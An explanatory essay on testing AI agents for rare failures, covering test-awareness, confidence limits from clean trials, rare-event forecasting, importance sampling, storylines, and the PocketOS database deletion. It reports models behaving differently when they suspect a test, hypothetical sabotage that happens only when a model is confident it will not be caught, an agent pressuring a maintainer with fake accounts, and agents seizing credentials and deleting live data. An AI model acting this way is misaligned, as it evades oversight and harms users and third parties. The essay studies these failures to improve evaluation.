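An agent might suspect that it is being tested in 80% of tests and 5% of real tasks. If it breaks the rule in 0.1% of tasks when suspicious and 1% otherwise, it would break it in 0.28% of tests and about 0.96% of real tasks. Leaving out one test environment at a time won't reveal this difference if all the environments are recognisable as tests.

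Many tests are easy for models to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations, including SWE-bench, as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

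A model may suspect that it is being tested because of the task or because of the environment, and AISI has tried to separate the two. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models repeat tasks from records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, using a simulated version of the tool. When the models had to choose between a real session and a simulated one, the best was right 62% of the time and most did no better than guessing, so the simulation was quite convincing. The models still suspected a test when a scenario gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of such cases when it could reason first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

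Suspicion that comes from the task distorts a forecast less than it seems to because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the agent will also be suspicious if the same tasks turn up in real use. In the formula, $r_{\text{use}}$ rises along with $r_{\text{test}}$ and the gap shrinks. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Models whose instructions said they were talking to real users still put a probability of 15% to 55% on being in an evaluation. But high-stakes tasks are rare in present use, so evaluators have few real cases to compare with.

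A model that can tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts when asked may also never consider whether it is being tested while it works. However, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that awareness of being tested sometimes changes behaviour. In tests for covert rule-breaking, explicit reasoning about being in a test can reduce covert actions, and interventions that remove this reasoning can increase them. Those tests therefore probably underestimated the rate of covert actions in deployment.

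An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that the error can also go the other way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

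Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that nobody would be hurt therefore doesn't reliably show that it would behave differently in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

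Good behaviour in a recognisable test is harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by the four models they tested, but acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. The doubt has grown with newer models. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Transformer, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this limits what its own tests of Astra can show.

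One way to check test results against deployment is to monitor real use. OpenAI says in its system card for Astra that it now monitors all the model's external work with tools for signs of misalignment, so it can compare how often these signs appear in real use and in tests. But it also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol was, so fewer warnings could mean either that the agent behaves better or that the monitor misses more.

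## Rare and unrepresented environments

Monitoring of real use reveals a dangerous failure only after it has happened. Evaluators would rather find it in tests, but their suite may not contain the environment that triggers it. They may have hardly tested environments of that kind, they may know of the kind without having built one, or nobody may have thought of it. What they can claim is different in each case:

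| Kind of environment | Example for an office agent | What evaluators can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Known, seldom tested | A colleague has locked the file | An upper limit on the failure rate there |
| Known, never built | Another firm's agent answers the email | How a failure could happen, and how much of the work it could affect at most |
| Not thought of | None, by definition | At best, how often new kinds of failure will turn up |

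### What clean trials show

Suppose an agent has a chance $p$ of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

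After 300 trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death may still have a death rate of nearly 10%.

If locked files come up in 2% of a 300-trial suite, the agent meets them six times. If it succeeds all six times, the upper limit on its failure rate for tasks with locked files is still 39%. If locked files are equally common in real use, they could cause failures in up to 0.8% of all tasks. To lower the 39% limit to 1%, evaluators need 300 trials with locked files and no failures. They can set up these trials directly, whereas random sampling would take about 15,000 trials to produce 300 with locked files.

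The rule fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose evaluators spread 300 clean trials over 20 randomly chosen offices, 15 in each, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the office. The 15 trials in one office then repeat a single check, so the sample size is 20:

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 14\%$$

The agent could fail every time in up to 14% of offices. If the 300 trials were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1%.

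Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction $f$ of trials in bad offices and never in the others. Fifteen trials will miss a bad office with probability $(1-f)^{15}$, so the limit on the share of bad offices is $0.139/\big(1-(1-f)^{15}\big)$:

| Failure rate in bad offices ($f$) | Limit on share of bad offices | Limit on overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.0% |
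| 10% | 17.5% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Evaluators who don't know $f$ should report the last row. Even that row is too optimistic if the offices share a builder's assumptions. If four builders made the 20 offices and failures depend on the builder, the limit is 53%.

Trials without failures are also weak evidence once conditions change. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs in September 2026, and the first ten went well. In the eleventh, the agent was clearing out a test copy of the project in which 614 folders were links to live files. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Even if all the jobs had been alike, ten successes would only put a 95% upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, and that limit doesn't apply to a job with a feature the earlier ones lacked.

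### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

By the rule of three, it takes three million trials with no failures to show that the failure rate is below one in a million tasks. Even that rate may be too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure will happen many times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from small tests. They start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and the more queries people send, the higher the largest of these chances will be. The method has four steps:

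1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches, the line is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b$$

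The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random draws tends to follow one of three distributions. Here, Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is straight on this scale.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks $-\log p$ by the same ratio. Suppose $p$ is $10^{-8}$ for the most dangerous query in 100 and $10^{-6}$ for the most dangerous in 1,000. Then $-\log p$ falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so the forecast for $p$ is $10^{-4.5}$ for 10,000 queries and about $10^{-2.5}$, or 0.3%, for a million.

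Jones and colleagues mainly tested this on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time. The new method is clearly better, but a developer who relies on a single forecast could still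 be badly wrong.

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the step from a thousand tests to billions of real queries.

*SCARCE* (2026) objects that such forecasts don't estimate how often a model breaks the rules across all its users, given a stated share of attackers. The rate depends heavily on that share. If 0.1% of users are attackers who succeed on 2% of turns, and everyone else triggers a violation once in a million turns, there will be about 21 violations per million turns. With 1% attackers, there will be about 200. The objection is fair for the tests on dangerous substances, in which every query was an attack. But the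 same method could start from a sample of ordinary traffic, and Jones and colleagues also show how to forecast the chance of at least one failure among $n$ queries.

This method is harder to apply to agents. Jones and colleagues could calculate the elicitation probability directly for most of their tests because they were looking for one specific sentence. An agent can delete a customer's records through many different sequences of actions, so evaluators would have to repeat each task and count the failures. A task with no failures in 100 trials has an estimated failure probability of zero, which gives no usable score. And in a suite of 20 environments, the ten highest scores are half the sample, so they don't represent a tail.

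### Searching for failures

Evaluators can also look for failures on purpose, by attacking the agent or by putting it in the worst offices they can build. If such a search finds 30 failures in 300 trials, it shows that the agent can fail, but the 10% rate doesn't estimate how often it will fail in future use. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others because it looks in the wrong place or stops too early.

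*Importance sampling* can turn such a search into a rate. Evaluators deliberately test dangerous situations more often than they occur, and then reweight the results as described earlier. If situation $s$ has probability $P(s)$ in real use and $Q(s)$ in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}\,\text{fail}_i$$

where $\text{fail}_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ failed and 0 otherwise.

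Suppose 1% of offices have folder links like the ones that misled Claude Code. Evaluators run 150 trials in such offices and 150 in ordinary ones, and see 30 failures, all in offices with links. Each of those trials has a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$, so the estimated rate is

$$\frac{30\times0.02}{300}=0.2\%$$

If the evaluators had drawn 300 offices at random, they would have had a 55% chance of seeing no failures. But the skewed sample gives a less precise estimate for ordinary offices. It includes only 150 of them, and seeing no failures there is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%, compared with 1% after 300 trials.

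The calculation needs both $P(s)$ and $Q(s)$. A red team (people who attack a system to find its flaws) chooses tests by hunch, so $Q(s)$ is unknown and the team's results show only that failures exist. $P(s)$ may be uncertain too. If evaluators know only that between 0.1% and 5% of offices have folder links, the failures from links could affect anywhere from 0.02% to 1% of tasks.

Very large weights also let a single failure distort the estimated failure rate. If one kind of office makes up 10% of real use but 0.1% of tests, a single failure there in 300 trials adds 33 percentage points. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) therefore requires the weight, $P(s)/Q(s)$, to have a known upper limit. Evaluators can guarantee a limit by drawing some of their tests from ordinary use. If they draw a fifth of their tests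 from ordinary use, no weight can exceed five.

Researchers can apply the same idea to the agent's own behaviour. For one fixed prompt, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. If the samples miss some of the ways the original model fails, the estimate can be far too low. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to that prompt, so evaluators would still need to know how often such prompts occur.

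### Storylines

Importance sampling can't help with an environment that nobody has built. If records show that such environments make up at most 5% of the work, failures there can affect at most 5% of tasks, but this doesn't limit how bad those failures could be.

Climate scientists have a similar difficulty with regional storms and droughts, which depend on wind patterns that models predict poorly. Shepherd (2017) argued in *Communicating uncertainty in circulation aspects of climate change* that likelihood ranges from collections of models generally leave scientists with low confidence in any result about wind patterns. Shepherd (2019) added in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* that scientists who speak only when they are confident avoid false alarms but may fail to give needed warnings.

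*Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) proposes describing how an event could unfold with a *storyline*, a physically consistent account of past events or of a plausible future, with no probability attached. It is meant to show what would drive the event and whether those drivers are plausible. Scientists can also work backwards from something a city must not lose and ask what would destroy it.

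The IPCC used a storyline for sea level in its sixth assessment. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of about 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100, but said that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. In the storyline for that higher rise, Antarctic ice shelves break up early, ice cliffs collapse behind them, and Greenland melts faster than projected. The IPCC calls this a *low-likelihood, high-impact outcome*, a term that covers outcomes whose probability is either low or not well known. The label therefore does not separate events known to be rare from events that may not be possible at all, a distinction that Katzav wanted to keep.

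An evaluator could write a storyline for an office agent that deals with other firms' agents:

An accountancy firm lets its agent edit supplier records and make payments of up to $5,000 without approval. In June, a supplier starts using its own agent to answer billing questions. The supplier has just stopped using a finance company to collect its invoices, but one of its files still lists that company's bank account. Its agent finds the old file and sends the wrong account number. The number doesn't match the firm's records, so the firm's agent asks for confirmation. The supplier's agent checks the same file and confirms the number. The manager who would normally phone the supplier is on holiday. At the end of the month, the firm's agent sends the wrong company 60 payments totalling $240,000, and nobody gets an alert because each payment is below the limit.

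Evaluators can test the links in this chain without simulating two whole firms. For example, they can check whether the agent accepts a confirmation that comes from the same source as the original claim. If it always asks a person instead, the chain stops at that step. If evaluators build the full environment and see no failures in 300 independent trials, they can put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in that situation, but they still won't know how often the situation occurs.

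One objection to storylines is that a detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Another is that the writer chooses which stories to tell. *Varieties of approaches to constructing physical climate storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues) finds that scientists build storylines differently for different purposes. Both objections are good reasons not to use a storyline as a forecast, but a firm can often make a decision without one. If phoning suppliers about changed bank details costs $1,200 a year and would prevent the $240,000 loss, the calls are worth making when the chance of the loss is above 0.5% a year. The firm only has to judge whether it can confidently rule out a chance that high.

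### Kinds of failure not yet seen

Evaluators can't write storylines about situations they haven't thought of, but if they have a random sample of real use, they can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. The Good–Turing estimator does this by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 40 kinds of failure each appear once in 1,000 sessions, the next session has roughly a 4% chance of producing a new one.

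Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if evaluators check it after every session and stop when it is low enough. The team tested it on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest guarantee, but the result depends on how finely evaluators divide failures. There were at most 1,033 failed sessions, or about two per category, so new categories were bound to keep appearing.

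The limit also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, and it gives a misnamed file the same weight as a deleted database. A limit calculated from a suite of simulated offices doesn't cover environments that the builders left out.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in detail. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.

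Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete anything. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so a single command deleted both within nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane's account is one side of a dispute in which he has hired lawyers. He quotes a "confession" by the agent, which is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation whatever the real cause.

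The companies involved differed in how far they could have foreseen this. Anthropic already knew that the model took credentials in rare instances. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's report on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage", and The American Bazaar adds that the model had used tokens belonging to other users. Railway knew about its tokens and backups, since customers had been asking for more limited tokens for years and its documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes the backups. Its chief executive responded to the incident with "We have evals for this", but it is unclear what those tests covered. PocketOS had not thought of the danger, because Crane did not know that the token could delete data.

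For an evaluator, the incident best fits the case of a known kind of environment that nobody had built. The damage came from a combination of at least four conditions, each familiar to somebody: a failed login, an accessible token with excessive permissions, deletion without confirmation, and backups stored with the data. If each were present in 10% of companies' systems, independently of the others, all four would occur together in one system in 10,000. Random tests would almost never include that combination, and a pairwise design guarantees only that each pair of conditions appears in some test.

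Evaluators cannot fairly be blamed for not testing this combination, since 20 such conditions give 4,845 possible sets of four, and the right one could be identified only in hindsight. Working backwards from the harm would have narrowed the search. An evaluator who asked how a customer could lose its data and its backups at once would soon have found the shared volume, and then the tokens that could delete it.

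Railway's chief executive later said the company had restored the data and changed its system to delay deletions, although Crane said significant gaps remained (globalcommunityweekly, *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*). A delay that leaves time to cancel a deletion protects customers from mistakes of any cause, including causes no evaluator has thought of.
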